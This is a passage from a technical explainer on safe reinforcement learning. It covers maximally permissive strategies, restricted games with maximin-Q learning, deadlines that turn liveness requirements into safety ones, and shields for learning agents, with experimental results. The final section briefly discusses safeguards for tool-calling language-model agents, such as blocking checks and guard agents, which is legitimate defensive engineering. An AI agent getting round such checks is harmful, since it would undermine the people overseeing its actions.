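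- G(e → X G not b): after an emergency, the machine never brews again.

Taken as a set of runs, the combination isn't a safety specification, because there is no limit on how long the machine may take to brew. But the machine doesn't control the emergency button. If it puts off brewing even for one step, somebody may press the button, and the machine can then never satisfy the request. So it has to respond on the very next step, and the combination is equivalent to a safety specification for any machine that must cope with every sequence of button presses. (Ehlers and Finkbeiner replace the first rule with G(c → X f), but this is too strict under their definitions, since a machine that brews on the next step also satisfies the original rule. G(c → X(f or b)) is the correct replacement.)

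Ehlers and Finkbeiner call such a specification a reactive safety property. A property belongs to this class exactly when there is an ordinary safety specification that the same systems satisfy. According to Wen and colleagues, maximally permissive strategies exist for exactly these properties. An engineer can therefore replace the original rule with the equivalent safety specification and run the deletion algorithm on it.

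Deciding whether an LTL formula is a reactive safety property is 2EXPTIME-complete. To prove the lower bound, Ehlers and Finkbeiner take any specification ψ and add G F a, where a is a new output that the system can switch on at any time. If some system can satisfy ψ, the combination isn't a reactive safety property, because the system can put off switching a on indefinitely. If no system can satisfy ψ, the combination trivially is one, since every system has already failed. A test for reactive safety would therefore also decide whether any system can satisfy ψ, a problem known to be 2EXPTIME-complete.

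### What the computation costs

An efficient version of the deletion algorithm counts the actions that are still good in each state. When it deletes a state, it goes through the transitions into that state and crosses out the corresponding actions. If this leaves another state with no good actions, it deletes that state too. It handles each transition once or twice, so its running time is linear in the number of transitions.

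The expensive part is the product. Wen and colleagues give a 2EXPTIME bound for computing a maximally permissive strategy from a safety formula, the same as for synthesis from a general LTL formula. They also identify a special case in which the time is linear in the number of transitions and the size of the formula. The specification must have the form

φ₀ and G φ₁

where φ₀ and φ₁ may only combine facts about the current step and the next one. The algorithm can then check each transition on its own, without an automaton. The robot's rule looks two steps ahead, so it doesn't have this form in the original MDP. In the product it does, because there it says only that the robot must never enter the violating state.

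One of Wen and colleagues' examples fits the special case. Two robots take turns on a square grid and must never be in the same cell. The other robot must move to a neighboring cell on each of its turns, while the controlled robot may also stay where it is. On a 10 × 10 grid, there are 19,800 collision-free states, counting whose turn it is, and the restricted game keeps 19,440 of them. The 360 deleted states are those in which the robots are in neighboring cells and the other robot is about to move. The controlled robot can always avoid these states, so no others need to be deleted.

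On a laptop, the synthesis tool slugs took 0.10 seconds to extract the strategy for a 3 × 3 grid, about 30 seconds for an 8 × 8 grid and 300 seconds for the 10 × 10 grid. From 8 × 8 to 10 × 10, the number of states grew by a factor of about 2.5 and the time by a factor of about 10, so in practice the time grew faster than linearly with the number of states.

Even a linear-time algorithm can be slow if the world has many independent parts. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, note that supervisor synthesis takes polynomial time in the number of states, but the number of states can be exponential in the number of processes. Ten robots with three places each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of places, not counting the automaton's states.

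## Learning the best behaviour inside the safe region

The robot's operating envelope allows three actions at the dock but doesn't rank them, because the ranking depends on rewards that the designer doesn't know. The algorithm of Wen and colleagues finds the best one in four steps:

1. Compute a permissive strategy for the specification, and a maximally permissive one if possible.
2. Remove every move that this strategy forbids. This gives a restricted game, which has no winning condition because the agent can no longer lose.
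3. Run a reinforcement-learning algorithm in the restricted game to find the strategy with the highest reward.
4. Translate that strategy back into the original game.

The first two steps use the specification and ignore the rewards. The third uses the rewards and ignores the specification.

### Building the restricted game

Wen and colleagues work with deterministic games in which every state belongs to either the agent or the environment, and its owner picks the next move, so all the uncertainty comes from the environment's choices. An MDP needs only a small change to fit this format. For example, when the robot picks "direct", the game moves to an intermediate state where the environment chooses between the dock and the workshop.

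For step 1 they use slugs, which accepts specifications in a fragment of LTL called generalized reactivity(1), or GR(1). A GR(1) specification requires the agent to obey certain step-by-step rules and reach certain goals infinitely often if the environment does the same with its own rules and goals. Solving the resulting game takes time polynomial in the number of its states. Slugs avoids listing states one by one by storing sets of them as binary decision diagrams, a compact encoding of true-or-false functions. Engineers still use the tool, and *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a pipeline for robot supervisors built on a customized version. For specifications of the form "φ₀ and G φ₁", slugs returns a maximally permissive strategy.

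If the permissive strategy needs memory, each state of the restricted game pairs an original state with a memory value. Runs and strategies then correspond to those of the original game, with the same rewards, as in the product MDP. Step 4 uses this correspondence to translate the learned strategy back to the original game.

The robot's restricted game has four states and six actions. With 5 points for the first arrival in the workshop on each trip and γ = 0.9, repeating "shortcut", "careful", "back" is worth 5/(1 − 0.9³), or about 18.5, from the dock. Staying for one step first lowers this to 16.6, and a detour to the corridor and back lowers it to 14.9. Q-learning in this game therefore learns the loop that earned 1.67 points per step in the first section. It needs no penalty, because "direct" in the workshop is no longer available.

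### Maximizing the worst case

Once an environment can make choices, one strategy can lead to many runs with different returns. Wen and colleagues score a strategy μ from a state s by the worst of them:

J(μ, s) = inf { r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … over all runs from s that μ allows }

Here "inf" is the largest number that no run falls below. The score is a return the agent is guaranteed whatever the environment does, whereas reinforcement learning usually uses the average return.

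The two criteria can disagree even when every option is safe. Suppose we relax the robot's rule so that it may spend three consecutive steps away from the dock but not four. After the shortcut, "direct" is then safe, because if it fails the robot still has time for "careful" and "back". A trip with "direct" takes two steps nine times in ten and four steps otherwise, so the robot averages about 2.27 points per step. A trip with "careful" always takes three steps and earns 1.67 points per step. A robot that maximizes its average return would therefore choose "direct", while one that maximizes its worst case would choose "careful", since "direct" might fail on every trip.

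This caution is more useful against a real opponent. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman trained programs to play a simple soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid. One used ordinary Q-learning and another used minimax-Q, which maximizes the worst case. Both trained against an opponent that moved at random. Each then won over 99% of its games against that opponent, but the Q-learner finished 11,300 games in 100,000 steps and the minimax player only 6,500. Littman then trained a new challenger against each of them. The minimax player won 35% of these games and the Q-learner won none. He attributes much of this failure to Q-learning's search for deterministic strategies, because both players in this game choose their moves at the same time and every deterministic attack has a perfect defense. When players take turns, some deterministic strategy is always optimal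 in the worst case, so the gap in soccer probably overstates minimax-Q's advantage in games like those of Wen and colleagues.

The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the reward criterion, since the restricted game covers everything the environment can do. Wen and colleagues note that their algorithm also works with other criteria, provided that an optimal deterministic strategy exists and the learning algorithm can find it. For a robot whose main problem is random breakdowns, the average return seems the more natural choice.

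### The maximin-Q update

To learn the worst-case strategy, Wen and colleagues use maximin-Q, a simple variation of minimax-Q. The table has an entry Q(s, a, o) for each state s in which the agent moves, each action a that the restricted game allows there, and each reply o that the environment can make. After a round that brings reward r and ends in s′, where the agent moves again, the algorithm computes

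V(s′) = max_b min_p Q(s′, b, p)

Q(s, a, o) ← Q(s, a, o) + α · [ r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a, o) ]

The second line is the ordinary Q-learning update. The first line differs from ordinary Q-learning because it scores each action b by the environment's most damaging reply p, then sets V(s′) to the highest score. Suppose one action at s′ has two replies worth 8 and 2, and another has replies worth 5 and 4. The actions score 2 and 4, so V(s′) = 4. With r = 1, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and an old entry of zero, the new entry is 0.5 · (1 + 0.9 · 4) = 2.3.

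Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, proved that this kind of learning converges in turn-taking games with finitely many states and actions. The learner must update every entry infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum (for example, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). The proof relies on a property of maximum and minimum. If two tables differ by at most ε in every entry, the resulting values V also differ by at most ε, and by at most γε after discounting. Repeated updates therefore shrink the error, and the shrinking learning rates average out randomness in the outcomes.

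Q-learning needs to try every action repeatedly. This made unrestricted Q-learning dangerous in the first section, but it is harmless in the restricted game because every action still available is safe.

It can still be hard to meet. Wen (2019) includes the same algorithm in the dissertation *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications* and adds that convergence requires "proper assumptions on the game structure". For instance, if the agent can never return to some state, it can't keep updating that state's entries unless somebody restarts the game. The agent can also undervalue an action if the environment never makes one of its possible replies during training. If the table starts at zero and all rewards are positive, the entry for that reply stays at zero, so the minimum selects it.

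### Why the result is optimal

The optimality argument has three premises:

1. Every run of the restricted game satisfies the specification.
2. Every winning strategy of the original game is still available in the restricted game.
3. The learner converges to the best strategy of the restricted game.

By premise 2, the agent can still follow any winning strategy of the original game in the restricted game, with the same worst-case reward. By premise 3, the learned strategy does at least as well, and by premise 1, it is also winning. The algorithm has therefore found a winning strategy with the best possible worst-case reward, without knowing the rewards in advance. Wen and colleagues state this as a theorem for specifications of the form "φ₀ and G φ₁", for which slugs supplies the maximally permissive strategy that premise 2 needs.

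Premise 2 generally fails for liveness specifications, because a maximally permissive strategy exists only if the specification is equivalent to a safety specification in that game. The agent then learns the best of the strategies that step 1 kept. If the permissive strategy includes all the memoryless winning strategies, as the definition requires, the learned strategy is at least as good as the best of these, but a strategy with memory may be far better.

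A designer in this position has to choose among permissive strategies before knowing the rewards. Newer methods for related probabilistic problems choose by a numerical score. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) gives every allowed state-action pair the same weight, and *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) uses a heuristic that maximizes a sum of permissiveness scores over the states. These scores are a sensible default, but they don't depend on the reward, so the strategy that allows the most actions can still exclude the most valuable one.

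Premise 3 fails when the game is too large for a table and the agent uses function approximation, such as a neural network that estimates Q from a description of the state. The convergence theorem above applies only to tables. Wen notes that training a neural network by gradient descent may not reach a global optimum, and that details such as the network's structure or even the random seed can drastically change its performance.

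The robot's behaviour remains correct under both failures because correctness follows from premise 1 alone. A poor permissive strategy still allows only correct runs, and a badly trained network, even one with random weights, can only rank the actions allowed in the restricted game. However, the agent must know exactly which state of the restricted game it is in, because the allowed actions depend on that state. If a second network guesses the state from camera images, premise 1 does not cover that network's mistakes.

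### Avoiding a moving robot

Wen and colleagues tested the method on small grids, starting with the two-robot collision game from the previous section. The controlled robot earned 1 point whenever its move put it diagonally next to the other robot, and nothing otherwise. It had to learn this rule by moving around. The discount factor was 0.9.

| Grid | States in which the controlled robot moves | Synthesis (s) | Learning (s) | Learning iterations |
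| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 72 | 0.10 | 4.28 | 90,000 |
| 4 × 4 | 240 | 0.21 | 16.35 | 320,000 |
| 5 × 5 | 600 | 2.20 | 43.12 | 850,000 |
| 6 × 6 | 1,260 | 19.40 | 88.69 | 1,810,000 |
| 8 × 8 | 4,032 | 30.29 | 305.77 | 6,050,000 |
| 10 × 10 | 9,900 | 300.00 | 771.73 | 15,620,000 |

Learning took longer than synthesis on every grid. It needed between about 1,250 and 1,580 iterations per state, so the number of iterations grew only slightly faster than the number of states. But the number of states grows roughly with the fourth power of the grid's width, since each robot can be in any cell. A 100 × 100 grid would have about 100 million states and, at the same rate, would need more than 150 billion iterations.

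For the 4 × 4 grid, Wen and colleagues could check that the learned strategy was optimal without relying on the convergence theorem. If the robot has to make at least k unrewarded moves before it can reach a diagonal position, then even a perfect strategy can't earn more than

γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + … = γᵏ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this bound is 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The learned values converged to exactly these numbers, so the robot can reach a diagonal position as fast as the bound allows and then stay diagonal after each of its moves, whatever the other robot does.

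The experiment is a weaker test of safety because the world and the model were identical. The robot could not have collided during its 15.6 million iterations unless the software had a bug.

### What a recurring visit costs

The second experiment added a liveness requirement on the 4 × 4 grid. The controlled robot had to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often if the other robot visited the remaining two corners infinitely often. The rewards stayed the same.

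In principle, the new requirement should barely reduce the learned values. The robot could follow its old strategy for a thousand moves, visit the corners and start again, and discounting would make the interruption negligible. But the plot in Wen's dissertation shows learned values between about 1.5 and 5.5, compared with 7.29 to 10 before. The permissive strategy had excluded the good strategies even though they were correct, so further learning could not recover them.

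The cause is easier to see with a simpler version of the requirement. In the third experiment, on a 3 × 3 grid, the robot had to visit either of two opposite corners infinitely often, regardless of what the other robot did. Wen and colleagues first computed a memoryless permissive strategy. Such a strategy can't allow any loop that avoids both corners, because the robot could then repeat it forever. It therefore can't let the robot circle near its rewards even once, though circling once wouldn't violate the requirement.

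Wen and colleagues solved this problem by adding a memory counter that tracks the number of moves since the last corner visit. They required the counter to stay below a maximum c, which forces a visit at least every c moves. They then computed a maximally permissive strategy for each of six values of c.

| Maximum counter value c | Highest learned value | Learning (s) | Learning iterations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
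| No counter | 5.74 | 9.87 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 9.70 | 190,000 |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16.00 | 330,000 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27.34 | 550,000 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 41.54 | 830,000 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 83.88 | 1,720,000 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 275.88 | 5,340,000 |

The values with a counter follow a simple formula:

10 − 0.9ᶜ / (1 − 0.9ᶜ)

This is the return of a robot that misses one reward in every c moves, with the first miss after c rewarded moves. So the robot seems to lose one point per forced visit in the worst case, and a longer deadline makes these losses less frequent. The value without a counter fits the same formula with c = 2, so the memoryless strategy in effect made the robot give up every second reward.

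### Turning liveness into safety with a deadline

Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety specification, which has a maximally permissive strategy. "Visit a corner infinitely often" has no bad prefix, but c moves in a row without a visit form a bad prefix for "visit a corner at least every c moves". The robot's original rule has the same form, since G(d or X d or X X d) is G F d, "always eventually the dock", with a deadline. Once the state includes the counter, the specification concerns only the current step and the next one, so the fast special case applies.

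Every strategy that meets the deadline also satisfies the original requirement, but the deadline excludes some strategies that satisfy the requirement and earn more reward. With the deadline, the theorem guarantees the best strategy among those that visit a corner every c moves. As c grows, the value of that strategy approaches the 10 points available without any visits, much as the return in the two-state game approached 100 without reaching it.

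Raising c from 4 to 20 also multiplied the learning time by 28, although the counter can make the game only about five times larger. The last increase, from 14 to 20, more than tripled the learning time but raised the value by only 0.16.

How long a deadline is worth using depends on the discount factor. A robot that loses one reward in every 20 moves gives up 1.4% of the maximum return with γ = 0.9 and 4.5% with γ = 0.99, because later losses count for more when γ is higher.

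A deadline can also be too short to meet. But if the agent can surely satisfy an unconditional "infinitely often" requirement in a finite game, a deadline as long as the number of states is always enough. Such games have memoryless winning strategies, and an agent following one can't pass through the same state twice between visits to the target states, since the environment could then repeat that loop forever. The resulting game may still be too large to learn in.

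This argument doesn't cover requirements that depend on the environment's cooperation. A robot may have to reach a room infinitely often, provided that somebody opens the door infinitely often. The door could still stay shut past any fixed deadline, so the robot can't guarantee that it will visit in time. Chance can also prevent a guarantee. If "direct" were the only way out of the workshop, it could fail c times in a row for any c, so the robot couldn't be sure of meeting any deadline.

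## Shields: enforcing the safe region on a coarse model

In Wen and colleagues' method, the agent learns in the restricted game, so synthesis has to cover every state the agent can distinguish. An agent that learns from camera images can distinguish far too many states for synthesis to cover, but most of the detail in those images is irrelevant to the safety rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues therefore compute the safe region on a small separate model that contains only the facts relevant to safety. The resulting shield sits between the agent and the world. The agent can use any learning algorithm, including a neural network, and can base its decisions on the full state of the world.

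### What the shield's model contains

The designer supplies an observer function f and an automaton. The function maps every state s of the MDP to a label f(s) from a finite set L, and the shield receives only this label. The automaton, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction of the MDP, models how labels and actions can follow one another. It reads a (label, action) pair at each step and rejects any sequence that is impossible under this model.

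The abstraction must accept every sequence that the real MDP can produce, because rejecting one can make the shield unsafe. It may also accept sequences that never occur, but accepting too many makes the shield stricter than necessary.

For the robot, a single yes-or-no observation is enough. Suppose it also carries one of 50 parts, which multiplies the number of MDP states by 50. The observer function can ignore the parts and even the difference between the corridor and the workshop, and output only "dock" or "away", because the automaton also reads the actions. The robot must be in the workshop after "shortcut" and in the corridor after "careful". After "direct", the label shows whether it reached the dock. If "away" ever follows "back", the automaton rejects, since the model has no such transition.

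An even coarser automaton could record only that "stay" keeps the robot at the dock and that any other action may leave it away from the dock. This automaton also accepts every real sequence. But according to this model, the robot might never get home once it has left, so "stay" would be the only safe action. The designer has to include enough detail for the shield to allow useful behavior.

### A water tank as a safety game

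Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Each second, the agent opens or closes the inflow valve. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way, which the agent has to learn. The safety specification has three parts:

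- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100): the tank never runs dry or overflows.
- G((open and X close) → (X X close and X X X close)): after closing, the valve stays closed for three seconds.
- G((close and X open) → (X X open and X X X open)): after opening, it stays open for three seconds.

The level is a real number, so the MDP has infinitely many states. A finite abstraction can track the level in whole litres and needs only the fact that each second the level rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed.

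The safety game runs this abstraction alongside an automaton for the specification. Each game state (q, m) pairs the specification automaton's state q with the abstraction's state m. In each round, the environment picks a label l, the agent picks an action a, and both automata read (l, a). The agent loses if it violates the specification while the abstraction still accepts. If the abstraction rejects first, the agent wins, because the shield only has to work when the environment conforms to the abstraction.

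The deletion algorithm for safe regions then gives the winning region W. When the game is in (q, m) and the label is l, the shield allows the actions

{ a : (δ(q, (l, a)), δ_M(m, (l, a))) ∈ W }

where δ and δ_M are the transition functions of the two automata.

The game for the tank has 602 states after Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations into one state and all automatic wins into another. The remaining 600 are consistent with 100 water levels times six valve conditions (open or closed, for one second, two seconds or longer).

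The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank to 100. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. Either action might well turn out to be safe, but the model doesn't rule out the tank filling or emptying.

The game has at most |Q| · |Q_M| states, where Q and Q_M are the state sets of the two automata. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the MDP. The tank's shield would stay the same if the agent also observed the water temperature and the price of electricity. Current tools follow this approach. TempestPy, presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), builds a reduced MDP from the state features relevant to the specification. For worst-case guarantees, it replaces random outcomes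 with an opponent's choices.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as the abstraction allows. A shield blocks an action only if, in some MDP consistent with the abstraction and the history so far, that action would create a positive probability of violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The action may still be safe in the real MDP, so the shield can block more than necessary.

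### Before the choice or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, and a post-posed shield acts afterwards.

| Step | Preemptive shield | Post-posed shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The shield reads the label and lists the safe actions. | The agent proposes an action. |
| 2 | The agent picks an action from the list. | The shield passes the action on if it is safe and otherwise substitutes a safe one. |
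| 3 | The environment moves and returns a reward. | The environment moves and returns a reward. |
| 4 | The agent learns from the action it picked. | The agent learns from the action that the shield passed on, and possibly from its own proposal. |
| 5 | The shield updates its state. | The shield updates its state. |

When the robot has just taken the shortcut to the workshop, a preemptive shield lets it choose only "careful". A post-posed shield lets it propose "direct" but replaces that with "careful".

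The preemptive version requires an agent that can choose from a changing list of safe actions. The post-posed version works even with a finished policy that can't be retrained, and the agent need not know that the shield exists. However, the action the shield substitutes for an unsafe one may be a poor choice, since the basic construction fixes an arbitrary safe action for each case. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent rank several actions. The shield carries out the first safe one and makes its own choice only if they are all unsafe. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, instead substitute the safe action closest to the proposed one. They call choosing the best substitute an open problem.

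### What to tell the agent about a replaced action

Suppose the agent proposes "direct", the shield carries out "careful" instead, and the environment returns a reward. The agent can update its entry for "careful" as usual. Alshiekh and colleagues give two options for updating the entry for "direct".

The first is to record a penalty for "direct". The agent then learns that the action is unsafe without taking it. But the final policy isn't guaranteed to avoid all unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The penalty also has to be large enough, because if every safe action in a state loses 5 points and the penalty is only 1, the agent will learn to propose blocked actions.

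The other option is to give "direct" the reward that "careful" earned. This is accurate as long as the shield is there, because proposing "direct" then has the same consequences as proposing "careful". But the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals and may make them all the time, so it depends completely on the shield.

### When learning still converges

A shield and an MDP together form another MDP, whose states combine the state of the world with the state of the shield. When the shield blocks a proposed action, that action has the same effect as its substitute. Under two conditions, any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on this one.

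First, the agent has to observe the shield's state as well as the world's. In the tank, a proposal to close the valve takes effect if the valve has been open for three seconds, but not if it has been open for one. If the agent saw only the water level, the same proposal at the same level could have different effects, which would violate the Markov assumption.

The agent doesn't need the shield's state when the specification restricts only the current label and that label determines the abstraction's state. In that case, the state of the world already contains everything the shield uses.

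Second, the shield's rule for choosing substitute actions must not change over time. It may choose at random, as long as the probabilities depend only on the world's state, the shield's state and the agent's ranking. Improving the rule partway through training changes the MDP that the agent is learning.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks. The two grid tasks used exact models, and the others used coarser ones.

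| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| Car circling a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s |
| Atari game Seaquest | surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface early without divers | – |
| Water tank | the three rules above | under 1 s |

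The car shows the advantage of a coarse model most clearly. It drove in an area of 480 × 480 pixels, moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. A neural network chose one of eight headings based on the car's exact position and direction, whereas the shield used only information about which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. With the shield, the car never crashed and learned faster. Without it, the car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

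In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine using only the screen image. The shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. It prevented all violations of the two rules, and the agent's score was about the same with and without it. This test was easier than one on a real submarine would be, because the simulator data were clean and real sensors could be wrong.

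The shields also sped up learning in the grids and the tank. In the tank, all agents eventually found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Part of the speed-up in the grids comes from the extra updates after blocked proposals, since an agent that ranks three actions can update up to four entries in one step.

On the 15 × 9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path. The agents with penalties settled on a worse path, as did those that proposed one action at a time. On the 9 × 9 grid, an agent with no shield but a large penalty for violations never reached the maximum reward. These results come from only two small grids, so they are weak evidence for a general rule about penalties.

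### Computing the shield only where the agent goes

A coarse model doesn't help when safety depends on many facts. To prevent collisions between robots, for example, the shield needs every robot's position, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that avoids computing every combination by analyzing only the situations that the agent may meet next.

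The method relies on the fact that many agents don't have to decide at every moment. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has no decision to make until it reaches the end. While it is on its way, the shield does the following:

1. It builds a small MDP of everything that can happen until the robot arrives and for h steps after that, including the other robots' possible moves.
2. For each option at the next decision point, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within that horizon.
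3. It blocks the options whose risk is too high compared with the safest option.

An option t is available if

δ · risk(t) ≤ risk of the safest option

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the minimum risk. If the risks are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, for example, it may choose either of the first two. The safest option is always available, so the agent never runs out of actions. If some option has zero risk within the horizon, every option with a positive risk is blocked for any δ above zero.

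Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each player tries to eat all its own apples first or to cut the other off. The shield computed the risks while the snake was moving through a corridor. This took less than a second in the worst case with a horizon of up to 17 steps. With 20 steps, it took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. The time grew exponentially with the horizon but hardly depended on the length of the snakes, although longer snakes have exponentially more possible positions. In an earlier study with a map of similar size, computing an offline shield with a horizon of 10 steps took about six hours.

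With a horizon of 15, a simple shielded Q-learning agent never lost to a collision during training. Afterwards, it won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an unshielded agent.

The online shield gives a weaker guarantee than the offline shield. It needs a model of how likely the other players are to make each move, and it limits the probability of a collision only over the next few steps, so a snake can still enter a dead end beyond that horizon. The risk calculation also assumes that the agent will choose the safest option at every later decision, but the shield doesn't force it to. The computation has no time limit, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the agent can wait if the shield isn't ready.

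### Obstacles that appear during the run

A robot in an unknown building has a model of its own motion but no map of the obstacles, so its safety specification changes whenever it detects a new obstacle. Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per possible obstacle in advance and combine them as needed.

The method divides the area around the robot into a grid and computes a shield for each cell that enforces "never enter this cell". With 400 cells, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles but only 400 shields to compute. When the robot sees obstacles, the method allows only the actions that the shields for all the occupied cells allow.

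This alone can leave the robot in a state with no allowed action. Suppose the robot must also obey a second rule, which forbids entering the corridor. The original rule allows taking the shortcut to the workshop, followed by "careful" and "back". The corridor rule also allows the shortcut, followed by "direct" until it succeeds. But in the workshop, the shield for the original rule forbids "direct" and the shield for the corridor rule forbids "careful", so under both rules the robot would be stuck there.

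So the method applies the deletion algorithm again to remove states without an action. In the example, it deletes the workshop and then "shortcut", and the robot has to stay at the dock. The result is maximally permissive for the combined rule, because any strategy that satisfies both rules uses only actions that both shields allow. Combining the shields this way is also faster than starting from scratch, because the separate shields have already ruled out many transitions.

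The robot also has to be safe from obstacles it can't see yet. Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside its field of view as one big obstacle, so each shield keeps the robot within the area it has already seen. After each step they try to compute a new shield for the new view. If the robot's current position isn't safe under the new shield, perhaps because an obstacle has just come into view, the old shield stays in force. The old shield still works under the main assumption, which is that obstacles don't move. The proof also requires a model of the robot's motion with known limits on disturbances.

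In simulations with a wheeled robot, computing the separate shields took between about 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, and was up to five times faster than recomputing it. Even updating is slow for this robot, whose model takes a step every 0.1 seconds. The robot also sometimes got stuck, because the shield keeps it safe but doesn't make it reach its goal.

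### Deadlines with moving targets

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces deadlines for visits to moving targets, such as a charging station on a vehicle. It expresses the rules in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that handles real-valued signals and explicit time limits. "Dynamic" in the title refers to the moving targets, and the formula stays fixed.

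Their method doesn't synthesize an automaton. It keeps a safety margin, which for a single visit is

margin = time left − worst-case distance / (agent's top speed − strongest disturbance)

The worst-case distance assumes that the target moves away at its own top speed until the deadline. If the charger is 30 metres away and can move at 0.5 metres per second, and the agent has 40 seconds left, the worst-case distance is 50 metres. An agent that can always make 2 metres per second needs 25 seconds for this, which leaves a margin of 15 seconds. With several visits ahead, the method computes a margin for each one in the planned order and uses the smallest. At every step it then makes the smallest change to the agent's action that keeps this margin from falling too fast. (Engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function.)

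The method assumes that the agent can immediately move in any direction and that the designer knows the maximum speeds and disturbances. The agent doesn't need to know where the targets will go.

In the first simulation, the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 time steps. It did so in 99.56% of cases during training. In the second, it had to visit two randomly moving targets within set times, stay at each for 10 steps, and recharge every 110 steps. Its success rate was 95.2%. According to Yüksel and colleagues, the failures were mainly late arrivals, which occur because the optimization may relax the condition when the agent can't move fast enough. A theorem bounds the delay, but the bound depends on how much the optimization relaxed the condition, so a designer can't promise a particular maximum delay in advance. This guarantee would not be enough for a battery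 that runs out after exactly 90 steps.

### What a shield costs

A shield can lower the reward in two ways. The rule may exclude profitable behaviour, as when Yüksel and colleagues' agents received less reward than unconstrained ones because they had to leave the high-reward area to recharge. The shield may also block more than the rule requires. In one of the Snake experiments, a strict shield that blocked any option with a collision risk above 1% led to slightly lower rewards in training than one with a limit of 50%. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

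Shielding often helps exploration, at least during training. In all the deep-learning experiments on Snake, shielded agents earned more during training than unshielded ones. An agent learns little about collecting apples from a game that ends in an early crash. But a shielded agent learns nothing about the crashes that the shield prevents, which becomes a problem if someone removes the shield.

Könighofer and colleagues measured this with an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks and cut off its opponent. They trained it in four ways and tested each version in 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. "Informed" shields penalized the agent 100 points for every action they blocked.

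| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had trained without one won most often. The penalties helped the agents trained with a shield, but those agents still won less often. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties make the actual danger harder to learn because they come too early, for actions that might lead to a crash several steps later.

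With a shield in place, all four agents did about equally well. So a designer with a good simulator could train the agent without a shield and add one before deployment. Shielded training is more useful when the agent trains in the real world.

The robot example shows why an agent trained with a shield can do so badly without it. Suppose the robot trains behind a post-posed shield that gives blocked actions the reward of their substitutes. After the shortcut, "direct" and "careful" have equal entries, so the robot may settle on "direct". Once the shield is removed, "direct" fails on one trip in ten and leaves the robot in the workshop for a second step. The robot never reached this state in training, so both entries there are still zero. If it picks at random, it breaks its rule with probability 0.1 · (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.055, or on about one trip in eighteen.

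A preemptive shield doesn't reliably solve this. The entry for "direct" would stay at its initial value of zero, so the agent would prefer other actions if their entries are positive but prefer "direct" if they are negative. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, which extends the method to agents that can't observe the full state, also found that agents make unsafe choices without a shield.

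### Shields for language-model agents

A language model can act by calling tools, for example to look up a customer or issue a refund. Rules for such agents often constrain the order of calls, which temporal logic can express. But as *SiLR* (2026) points out, classical shields assume a fixed set of actions. A tool call contains arguments such as names and amounts, so the number of possible calls is practically unlimited. Most safeguards for these agents have instead been checks that can block an action before it runs, separate guard agents, or rule languages.

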